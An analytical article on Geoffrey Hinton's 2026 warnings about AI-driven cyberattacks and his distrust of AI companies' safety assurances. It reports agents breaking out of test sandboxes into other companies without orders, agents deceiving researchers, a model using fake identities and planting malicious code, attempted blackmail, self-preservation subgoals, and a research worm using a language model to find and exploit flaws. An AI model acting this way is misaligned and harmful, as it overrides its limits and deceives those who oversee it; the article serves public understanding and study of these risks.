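# Geoffrey Hinton's August 2026 forecast of more AI-driven cyberattacks and his distrust of technology companies' assurances

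## What Hinton said in Las Vegas in August 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence, said at a conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026 that he expected "lots of nasty cyberattacks". He also said that companies investing in AI have a vested interest in telling people that it won't go rogue. Hinton and the press use "rogue AI" for an AI system that acts in ways its operators did not intend, whether or not malice is involved.

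Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, spent his career on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Modern chatbots are neural networks. He received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work, which includes an early network called the Boltzmann machine. *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's report on an earlier speech of his, describes that network. Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". While working at Google, he felt the kind of vested interest he later spoke about. He left in 2023 and, as Fortune (2023) reported, explained that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said.

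### The occasion

The Ai4 conference ran from 4 to 6 August at the Venetian. Its organiser, Ai4 (2026), counted more than 12,000 attendees from 100 countries. Hinton gave a keynote, "Architects of Intelligence", on Wednesday 5 August. Washington (2026), who attended, had described it beforehand as one of the most anticipated sessions of the event. Hinton then took questions at a press conference.

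Hinton shared the stage with two other AI researchers, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Li, of Stanford, created ImageNet, a collection of images that drove much of the progress in computer vision, and now runs the start-up World Labs. Ng helped launch the AI research group Google Brain and co-founded the online teaching company Coursera. Both accepted that AI brings security risks but thought the public talk of danger had become extreme. Ng accused leading AI companies of stoking fear to get laws passed against open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the maker's control.

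The subject of the week was AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a human instruction for each. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models broke into three companies. On the day of the keynote, Meta disclosed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a security test, after a testing partner's mistake gave the model internet access, the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press) reported in *“AI教父”拉响警报* (2026).

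### On stage

CNN reporter Matt Egan (2026) writes in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton found the break-ins "somewhat scary" and told the audience, "I anticipate there will be lots of nasty cyberattacks." But Hinton stressed that "the future is very uncertain". He also responded to the objection that defenders may have more resources than attackers, saying that "the attacker only needs to be successful once", while the defender has to succeed every time.

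Hinton also described a computer worm from recent research at the University of Toronto, according to *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026), a report for the trade magazine R&D World. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, getting into each one through a flaw in its software or set-up. Hinton said that a conventional worm looks for the same flaw everywhere, so owners can stop it by repairing that flaw. The Toronto worm uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and he said it "looks around and finds a new security flaw". He called this scary "because it can keep spreading".

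WAV Group's *AI Legends* (2026), a listener's account for the real estate trade, paraphrases the same point more loosely. In that account, Hinton was less worried about AI speeding up routine hacking than about more creative attacks that find new vulnerabilities as they move from one computer to the next.

Much of the session was about other topics, especially jobs. Hinton estimated that AI would be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", then added "probably less", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*. He compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which did not want regulation either. He said regulation is really the steering wheel, but the AI industry has spent heavily on persuading people that it is the brake and that developing AI is the accelerator. He wanted the law to at least require companies to test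 powerful systems before release and disclose the results to government.

Near the end, the panellists had to imagine a headline about AI five years in the future. Hinton described one future with large productivity gains and something close to abundance, and another in which something goes badly wrong. His examples of the latter included rogue AI conducting devastating cyberattacks. He did not call the bad future inevitable, and WAV Group's listener understood his closing message to be that people should do everything they can to bring about the good one.

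### To reporters

At the press conference, Hinton turned from attacks to control. On 13 August, Nevada Week, a local public television programme, broadcast a four-minute report on the conference, Vegas PBS's *The Future of AI* (2026). It includes a recording of a passage from these remarks that Egan printed only in part.

In Egan's version, Hinton says that these systems are getting smarter and that, as they do, their intentions will grow more complex and they will become better able to "escape control". Egan leaves out several sentences of reasoning that are in the recording, so the remark sounds like a hunch rather than an argument someone can examine. In the recording, Hinton explains that an agent given a goal has to create subgoals to reach it, just as somebody who wants to get to Europe has to get to an airport first. He says self-preservation is one subgoal that researchers have already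 seen agents generate, because a smart agent works out that it won't achieve anything if it ceases to exist.

Hinton concluded that people will not keep control "in the simple way" of outthinking the machines. He proposed instead making AI benevolent, so that it cares more about people than about itself. He had proposed much the same at the previous year's Ai4, where he asked for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". Egan reported that Hinton thought this approach might still work "because we're still in control".

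### How firm the wording is

Egan quotes Hinton as saying that "companies investing in AI have a vested interest in telling you two things": that it won't go rogue, and that it won't cause mass unemployment. Egan does not give the setting, but the quotation directly follows another, that there is a lot to be worried about and that there could be problems unless people worry now. Buntz and The Current both report that Hinton made the worry remark on stage. A later commentary, *Humankind is already losing control of AI*, places it at the press conference, but the two reporters who covered the keynote are better witnesses. Hinton therefore probably made the vested-interest remark in the keynote too.

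| Remark | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Lots of nasty cyberattacks"; the attacker needs one success; the future is "very uncertain" | Stage | Egan |
| Sandbox escapes are "scary" or "somewhat scary" | Stage | Buntz, Egan |
| Attacks that find new vulnerabilities as they spread | Stage | Buntz, WAV Group |
| "A lot to be worried about" | Stage | The Current, Buntz; Egan without a setting |
| Companies' "vested interest" | Probably stage | Egan |
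| Smarter systems will be better able to "escape control" | Press conference | Egan; recording by Vegas PBS |
| "Nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years | Unclear | Egan |

The reports agree on substance but differ slightly in wording. Buntz has "a lot to worry about" where The Current has "a lot to be worried about", and the recording shows that Egan tidied Hinton's "just we outthink them" into "just outthinking them". Such changes are ordinary in reporting, but they are a reason not to rely on any single word.

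Egan is the only source for the forecast itself. Buntz and WAV Group support its general meaning, since both heard Hinton warn about AI's growing ability to attack computers, but neither reports the sentence. Washington, who was in the hall, wrote a recap of the keynote that is mostly about work. It mentions Hinton's concern that future systems could get around the safeguards their builders gave them, but it doesn't mention cyberattacks.

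### Three kinds of attack

An AI-driven cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which AI does a substantial part of the work, whether or not a person ordered it. That covers three rather different events:

- AI-assisted: a person carries out the attack with AI's help, for instance in writing a fraudulent email or searching code for a vulnerability.
- AI-run: a person sets the target, and AI carries out most of the attack.
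- Unordered: an agent attacks a target that nobody told it to attack.

Hinton's examples in Las Vegas covered all three kinds of attack, and he did not separate them. Nobody ordered the sandbox escapes. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, presenter Amna Nawaz described OpenAI's agents as having hacked into another company "without being told to do so". The Toronto worm comes closest to an AI-run attack, but the boundary is a little blurred because somebody would have to release it and nobody would choose the individual victims after that. The point that an attacker needs to succeed only once is an old argument about human attackers and defenders, and it applies whether the attacker uses AI for one step or for all of them.

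Hinton's later statements explicitly cover both AI acting on its own and people misusing it. In September, he argued that AI could become dangerous to people even without a bad actor, through subgoals of its own (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In November, he told the Guardian that he expected an attack on energy systems. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, described the culprit as AI acting either alone or directed by "nefarious actors".

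The breadth matters because evidence for Hinton's forecast is not automatically evidence against the companies. A company that promises its AI won't go rogue has made a promise about attacks that nobody ordered. If criminals used AI to launch many nasty attacks next year, Hinton's forecast would come true without that promise having failed. An agent might also escape from a test and do little damage, which would embarrass the company but add almost nothing to the count of nasty attacks.

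### From quotation to headline

CNN headlined Egan's report "Brace for more rogue AIs", though the forecast Egan quotes contains neither "rogue" nor "AI". The headline is a fair summary of what Hinton said that day, given his remarks to reporters about AI escaping control, but it narrows his forecast from attacks of any origin to attacks that no person ordered.

Other outlets went further. Dunya News' *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns advanced AI could become harder to control* (2026), a Pakistani report with a Toronto dateline, said he warned that attacks would become "more frequent and sophisticated", which is more precise than anything in the eyewitness quotations. It also said he treated the break-ins as an early stage of "AI-assisted hacking", although no person was using those agents to hack the companies they broke into. The Cailian Press headline said that humans may be unable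 to defeat the next generation of AI models, but Hinton had ruled out one method of control, outthinking the machines, and proposed another. The commentary *Humankind is already losing control of AI* draws on the press conference at which he said that people are still in control.

The word "rogue" is in dispute. In *'Going rogue'*, a Fortune column published two days after the keynote, Ahmed (2026) asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) as if they were people. Hinton does talk about them that way, referring to their intentions and self-preservation.

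### What the forecast lacks

Hinton gave no number or date for his forecast. He also did not define "nasty", which could mean costly, widespread, life-threatening or merely unpleasant for the victim. Nor did he give a baseline for "lots". The quoted sentence does not explicitly say that attacks will increase, though the context strongly suggests that he meant this. Criminals and governments were mounting damaging cyberattacks long before AI agents existed. Depending on how they interpret his words, readers could therefore consider the forecast fulfilled on the day he made it or never accept that it has been fulfilled.

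The coverage gives figures for Hinton's other forecasts, but none for the number or timing of cyberattacks. He estimates that AI will surpass people at everything in "the next few to 20 years," and Egan mentions the 10% to 20% chance Hinton has given of AI eventually wiping out humanity.

Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, made a more definite forecast in October 2024 at a lecture series that Hinton hosts. He predicted that AI would be better than humans at cyber offence by the end of the decade, as CFJC Today's *AI will get better than humans at cyber offence by 2030* (2024) reported. His prediction has a deadline and a comparison with humans, though people could argue over how to measure it.

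In November, Hinton made a more definite forecast in the Guardian interview that Landymore reported: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He had in mind an AI-powered attack on energy generation, not necessarily a nuclear accident. It would cause a "massive brownout" that takes down the world's financial system or its power grids for an extended period. He thought people could recover from it, and that it might make world leaders pay attention. This forecast can be proved wrong because it names a kind of event and a deadline, the end of 2027. But it is much more extreme than his vaguer August claim, which would be true if there were a good many bad attacks, even without a catastrophe. Whether the November forecast comes true will therefore tell us little about whether the August one was right.

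## Hinton's case that AI-driven cyberattacks will increase

Hinton has never set out the reasons for his August forecast in one place. His remarks in Las Vegas, and in interviews before and after, fit together as an argument with four premises:

1. AI models are getting more capable, including at hacking.
2. Capable agents create subgoals that nobody gave them, and some of those subgoals lead to break-ins.
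3. AI makes attacks cheaper and more inventive.
4. Defenders can't stop every attack.

If these premises are right, more attacks will get through and some will be nasty. The premise about subgoals concerns AI acting without being told to. The premise about cost and inventiveness mostly concerns people misusing AI, because criminals and governments consider what an attack costs before ordering one. Growing capability and imperfect defences matter in both cases.

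The forecast therefore doesn't depend on Hinton being right about subgoals or AI escaping control. Even if every agent did exactly what its user asked, criminals could still use agents to mount more and better attacks.

### Growing capability

This is the least disputed part of Hinton's argument. Buntz reported that even Ng, who thinks the talk of danger has gone too far, said on the same stage that training on the public internet makes models potentially good at everything from school exams to cyberattacks.

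Others go further. In *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese round-up of warnings by AI pioneers, Dong (2026) reports a September blog post by Yoshua Bengio, who with Hinton laid much of the groundwork for modern neural networks. Bengio wrote that today's systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to act against human interests and do serious harm. He added that recent incidents showed AI planning over days or weeks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the models the most powerful cyber weapons ever created because they can find and exploit vulnerabilities on a large scale. But he disagrees with Hinton about why agents break out. He blamed the summer's incidents on weak containment, not on any inner drive towards autonomy.

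### Subgoals that nobody set

Most subgoals, like getting to the airport in Hinton's Las Vegas example, are specific to the task, but a few help with nearly any task. Hinton told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, that one very general subgoal is to "get more control". He said the research question was how to prevent AI from ever wanting to take control, and that nobody knew the answer. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals end up seeking the same means, such as control, resources and their own survival.

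This can easily lead to a cyberattack. Suppose an agent needs something stored on a computer it has no permission to use. If nothing in its training or surroundings prevents it from breaking in, it may do so to complete its task, without any wish to harm the computer's owner. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who also attended Ai4, described the July break-ins to Egan in much the same way. He called the models amoral, not evil, and said they were "just trying to complete their goals".

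Hinton gave a fuller version in September, in an interview with the Atlantic that Ma reported. He imagined an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that getting rid of people is the best method. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and that getting rid of them probably wasn't what they meant.

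This example partly weakens Hinton's argument, because it suggests that some dangerous subgoals come from too little intelligence and that more capable models might be safer in this respect. Hinton answers that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. He said the main concern of these systems at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being. He also thought that a system much smarter than people would often take control because that is how to get things done. The subgoal premise therefore depends both on how clever agents are and on whether training makes them give weight to what their users intended.

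The incidents so far give this premise some support. Hinton pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, where by his account the agents worked out how to collaborate and then conspired to deceive the human researchers about what they had done. But he also noted that their task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw. They had been assigned to hack, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The case is good evidence that agents take steps nobody ordered, but weaker evidence that they have a general tendency to seek control or survival.

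According to Egan, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, revealed the day before Hinton's keynote that in a test, Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Hinton also mentioned cases in which an AI tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened its task. These cases don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, which anyone would need to know to predict "lots" of attacks from subgoals alone.

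### The Toronto worm

Hinton cited the University of Toronto's computer worm on stage as evidence for cheaper and more inventive attacks. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues published the study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, in June 2026, two months before the keynote.

The study starts from a trade-off that attackers have always faced. A team of experts can tailor an attack to a particular organisation, but this takes time and skill, so they concentrate on valuable targets. A worm can reach huge numbers of computers with almost no extra effort, but it only works on those with flaws its author prepared for. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Yet a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months, and patched computers were safe from that route. Guan and colleagues wanted to know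 whether AI could remove the trade-off by tailoring an attack to each machine while spreading like a worm.

The researchers released a prototype worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which ran various versions of Linux and Windows and imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They had planted at least one vulnerability in every machine, either a documented flaw in particular software or a more general weakness, such as a default password or careless settings. They gave the worm no advance information about the network or its flaws, and no human helped it after launch. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI.

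The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. In an average run:

| Result | Machines, out of 33 | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Worm correctly identified the vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm took over the machine | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm copied itself to the machine | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm took over an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. Guan and colleagues give the figure as 73.8%, which appears to be the share of the machines whose vulnerability the worm had identified. The error is small and doesn't affect the finding. The worm copied itself through about five generations in an average run and seven at most.

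Single attempts were much less impressive, with the worm taking over a machine in only 44% of them. In about two thirds of the failures, it had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable method but then written badly formed attack code, with mistakes such as mismatched quotation marks. It did well overall because its copies kept trying. Even so, roughly three machines in ten held out for the whole week. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts would be enough to take over a machine about 19 times out of 20, so the attempts were clearly not independent. Some machines stayed much harder to take over than others, however often the worm tried.

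The most direct evidence on inventiveness is that the worm did about equally well against documented flaws and general weaknesses, with average success rates per machine of 52% and 55%. The general weaknesses have no ready-made attack to copy, so the worm had to work out what was wrong with each machine and write an attack to suit it.

The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm had access to public information about these flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three machines, a single document with published attack instructions was enough, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. This is evidence that a small model can use newly published security information, but not that it can discover such flaws itself. This matters for defenders because organisations often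 take weeks or months to install a patch after a flaw becomes public.

Guan and colleagues argue that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs its model on computers it has captured. In the main experiment, however, a shared pool of processors supplied all the computing power, so the speeds measured there may overstate how fast the worm would be on captured machines, as the researchers acknowledge. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model and a working copy of itself on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts, which is enough to make the cost claim plausible.

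Even so, the worm was slow. It took about five days to reach half the network, according to the Q&A that Guan and colleagues published with the study, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. A defender watching the network would have had time to notice, but the researchers expect that time to shrink as hardware and models improve.

The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had a security flaw, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or any other tool that would detect or block an intruder. The network was "flat", so a worm on one machine could try to reach all the others. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and think that even basic division of a network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm's reach. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the share of a real company's computers that the worm would compromise.

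But the prototype was also weak. The researchers chose not to give it any means of hiding, and it left obvious traces. They also used a small model that was already behind the best available. A criminal group would have no reason to accept either limitation. The experiment does not show how a stealthier worm with a better model would do against a defended network, which is the comparison that matters most for Hinton's forecast.

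The worm also offers a modest example of an agent finding its own subgoals. Several times, it rewrote its own code after failed attempts, sometimes to get round security controls on the machine, although nobody had told it to modify itself. Guan and colleagues had to keep all their containment outside the machines it could reach. Rewriting itself was not far from its orders, however, because its assigned goal was to take over as many machines as possible and its instructions encouraged it to write scripts for that purpose.

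### Hinton's description of the worm

Hinton was right that the worm "finds a new security flaw" if he meant a different flaw from the one on the previous machine, and this is the study's main finding. A listener could easily have thought he meant a flaw that nobody knew about before, known as a zero-day, but Guan and colleagues state that the prototype does not exploit zero-days. It used known flaws that the machines' owners had not patched, faulty settings and common kinds of weakness.

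An owner can fix known flaws and change default passwords before any worm arrives, but can't patch a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered. Ordinary security work would help a lot against the Toronto worm if people did it thoroughly and quickly. But most real attacks already rely on known weaknesses of this sort, according to the researchers, and many organisations leave them open for a long time.

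Hinton's stronger-sounding claim is true of some other AI models. Guan and colleagues note that the largest models can find previously undiscovered vulnerabilities, and they undertook their study partly because public debate had concentrated on those models and dismissed small ones. The worm showed that a small, free model can attack many different machines. Hinton's sentence merges these two abilities, which the Toronto study did not combine.

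His other remark, that the worm is scary "because it can keep spreading", is fair as a comparison with older worms, since a single patch would not stop this one. But its growth slowed during the experiment as it ran out of machines that were easy to infect, and it would have had fewer machines to try on a well-segmented network.

### From "bad actors" to a blackout

Hinton's earliest warning on the subject was about people misusing AI. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that when he left the company in May 2023, he spoke of how hard it can be to stop "bad actors from using it for bad things". He didn't specify cyberattacks, and the remark is too general to count as much of a forecast. Six months later, he warned Rothman about AI seeking control. He had therefore made both parts of his present argument by the end of 2023, but had not yet combined them into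 a prediction about hacking.

He was more specific in an interview for the Nobel Prize's website, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He listed cyberattacks, job losses and fake videos among the risks that arise while "people are still in charge". He said bad actors would use large models to craft better attacks, beginning with phishing (sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files). He also said that phishing attacks had gone up 1,200% in the previous year, "probably largely" because of large language models.

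Hinton's figure of a 1,200% rise in phishing attacks is weak evidence. He gave no source for it and was guessing when he linked the rise to language models. The figure would mean 13 times as many attacks, but it counts phishing messages rather than successful break-ins, and attackers can send many more messages without fooling many more people.

Hinton also gave a different number in June 2025 on the podcast The Diary of a CEO (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). He said cyberattacks in general had increased by 12,200%, which would mean 123 times as many. The digits are so similar that the larger number is probably a slip for the smaller one. Neither number should carry weight in judging whether his forecasts are sound.

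In another 2025 interview, Hinton told Brook Silva-Braga of CBS News that AI was going to be "very good at designing cyber attacks", according to a passage reproduced by My Money Blog. He no longer thought Canadian banks were safe, although he considered them very well regulated compared with American ones. He "wouldn't be at all surprised" if an attack took one down in the next ten years, a forecast that can be checked. *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, the CBS News report, put his fear of losing control in its headline, but the practical precaution he described was against theft.

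Silva-Braga asked what taking down a bank would mean. Hinton gave the example of an attack that would sell the shares his bank held for him and leave him without the money. Because of this risk, he had spread his savings over three banks. This shows that he took the risk seriously, though dividing money between banks costs little and would be sensible even for someone who thought the danger was small.

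Hinton's language became stronger after Las Vegas, and he now described AI itself as the attacker. In a BBC interview on 10 September 2026, reported by Dong, he warned that AI systems might launch devastating cyberattacks and design very nasty biological viruses. Asked whether there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, he answered that 10% was not unreasonable, but stressed that such a risk is hard to estimate.

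Six days later he spoke at a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened for senators of both parties. The other planned speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures, Ma reported. He later said that the senators had responded well to a comparison with the American drug regulator, which requires evidence that a medicine is safe.

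The "Chernobyl" forecast followed in November. *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026), the Guardian's report of the interview, summarised it more cautiously than Hinton had, as a warning that AI "could trigger" an incident such as a temporary blackout. Hinton did not retreat from his firmer wording, and Channel 4 News carried the warning again on 20 November in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

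| When | Forecast or warning | Attacker | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Bad actors will use AI for bad things | People | None | True, but hard to get wrong |
| Nobel interview | People will craft better attacks with AI, starting with phishing | People | None | Broadly right; the growth figure is unsupported |
| 2025 | An attack might take down a Canadian bank | Unspecified; AI designs the attack | About 2035 | Open |
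| August 2026 | "Lots of nasty cyberattacks" | People or AI | None | No agreed test |
| September 2026 | AI might launch devastating cyberattacks | AI | None | Open |
| November 2026 | A "Chernobyl" in power or finance | People or AI | End of 2027 | Open |

Hinton was right that people would use AI for more than writing convincing phishing emails, the use he had mentioned first. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which attackers bypassed the safeguards of the company's coding agent and had it carry out 80–90% of the operation by itself, including scouting targets, developing attacks and stealing passwords and data. The July 2026 break-ins also fit his older worry about agents taking steps that nobody assigned, though they don't establish why the agents took them.

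Hinton's forecast changed in three ways over time. The attacker, at first always a person, could now be the AI itself. The predicted damage grew from one bank to the world's financial system or whole power grids, and the period in which he expected it shrank from ten years to about fourteen months. Events by the summer of 2026 gave him good reason for the first change, and the worm and the break-ins also made further attacks more likely. But neither the Toronto experiment nor the incidents he has cited show that an AI-driven attack could keep a power grid down for an extended period, which goes far beyond breaking into a company's computers.

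## Hinton's case for distrusting technology companies' assurances

Hinton has two reasons for doubting a company that promises to keep its AI under control. The first is that the company makes more money if people believe the promise. The second is that he doesn't think people can control machines much smarter than themselves by outthinking them, so even a sincere company could fail. Only the second reason would apply to a university or government laboratory that built the same machine.

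### The tobacco comparison

In Las Vegas, Hinton said that companies investing in AI have an interest in telling people it won't go rogue or cause mass unemployment. Buntz reported him as saying that "all industries would like not to be regulated," with tobacco as his example. Hinton concluded that society could not let "people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg" make the rules for AI. Musk's SpaceX and Zuckerberg's Meta both develop AI models.

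In comparing AI companies to tobacco companies, Hinton accused them of not wanting regulation and of spending heavily to persuade people that it only slows AI down. Most industries don't want regulation, including some with safe products. At least in Buntz's account, Hinton didn't accuse AI companies of denying harms that their own research had shown them, which is what made tobacco companies notorious.

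### How much an interested statement is worth

A company's claim that its system is safe may be true even if the company benefits from making it, but the claim is weaker evidence because the company might have made it either way. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the company would be to make it if the system were safe than if it weren't.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a new AI system is safe. The company would call it safe 95% of the time if it is, and 80% of the time if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such systems, the company would vouch for 665 of the 700 safe ones and 240 of the 300 unsafe ones. About 73% of those 905 assurances would be correct, so hearing one would raise the outsider's estimate from 70% to 73%.

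An admission of a problem is much stronger evidence than an assurance of safety. On the same numbers, the company would admit a problem with 60 of the 300 unsafe systems and, through excessive caution or a mistake, with 35 of the 700 safe ones. Unsafe systems account for 60 of those 95 admissions, so an admission raises the outsider's estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe from 30% to about 63%.

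| What the outsider hears | How often, if the system is safe | How often, if it is unsafe | Chance that it is safe (70% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company calls it safe | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| Company admits a problem | 5% | 20% | 37% |
| Independent tester calls it safe | 95% | 20% | 92% |

The ratio between the two middle columns determines how much each report should change the outsider's belief. For the company's assurance it is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, and a ratio of 1 would not change the belief at all. For the admission it is 4 to 1 in favour of "unsafe". The independent tester in the last row is as likely as the company to pass a safe system but much less likely to pass an unsafe one.

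Even in this example, the assurance raises the estimate a little. Hinton's argument is therefore a reason to give companies' promises little weight, but not to treat them as a sign of danger. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that a company would call an unsafe system safe 80% of the time. If the figure were 20%, the company would deserve as much trust as the independent tester, whatever its financial interest. Hinton hasn't estimated this figure, and a general remark about vested interests isn't enough to estimate it. The companies' record, which a later section examines, is better evidence.

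### The 2024 letter

Two years earlier, Hinton had endorsed a more careful version of the argument in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed the letter, and Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special forms of corporate governance would not be enough to change this.

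The signatories added a point missing from Hinton's remark in Las Vegas, that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how serious the risks are. At the time, they wrote, companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public. A vested interest matters much less when other people can check the claim, but few people outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model.

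Employees could fill part of the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding money they had earned
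- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, so long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees all signed anonymously, which fits the letter's statement that some signatories feared retaliation but doesn't show whether that fear was justified. The letter is good evidence that insiders saw the incentive. It is weaker evidence of what companies had done because of it, since it gives no example of a company making a false statement about safety.

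Other insiders have described similar pressures since. In September 2026, two Google DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, wrote that competition might weaken companies' incentive to keep their models' reasoning transparent, and that regulation could help. The Chinese report *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (凤凰网科技, 2026) said they were criticising a "worrying" decline in transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, they too had a vested interest, although that doesn't make them wrong.

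### Company heads who warn of disaster

The biggest difficulty for Hinton's account is that several heads of AI companies have been saying roughly the opposite of what he says they have an interest in saying. Hinton knows this, because he signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* records.

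Amodei has warned about AI most persistently. In May 2025, he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, Buntz reported. He wanted companies and the government to stop sugar-coating this. In a long essay published in January 2026, he wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Semafor's summary lists AI seizing power among the disasters he considered plausible.

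He then asked for regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties should have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. He also wrote that there was a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job losses, despite efforts to prevent them.

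In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). FINRA is the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In the same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research, and wrote that competition discouraged companies from slowing down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

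The most specific warning came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

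Day (2026) reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* that Altman agreed with Dario Amodei and promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". The three men had some prompting. Murphy (2026) noted in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that an Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier, accusing industry leaders of "gambling with our lives".

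None of this strictly contradicts Hinton's claim that companies have an interest in denying the danger, because people sometimes act against their interests. But several of the leading companies openly act against this one, so it is a poor guide to what they will say. If Hinton was describing the industry's public statements, he was wrong about Amodei on both of the subjects he named.

Hinton's distrust fits Jensen Huang better, since Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Huang said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction was "not grounded on science". Buntz quoted Huang as saying that AI would make some jobs obsolete but create many others. But in the interview in which he attacked Hinton, Huang also said that AI laboratories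 should not ship systems they do not control.

Hinton also oversimplifies the companies' interest in the case of jobs. A company that sells AI to employers has an obvious reason to tell them that AI saves labour, even if it would rather reassure workers and legislators. Investors may like to hear this too. When the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its head, Jack Dorsey, presented the cuts as a bet on AI, and the share price rose about 22%. Buntz pointed out that Block likely had other reasons for the cuts, having nearly tripled its staff since 2019, but the case still shows that talk of AI replacing workers needn't frighten shareholders.

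### Whether warnings serve the companies too

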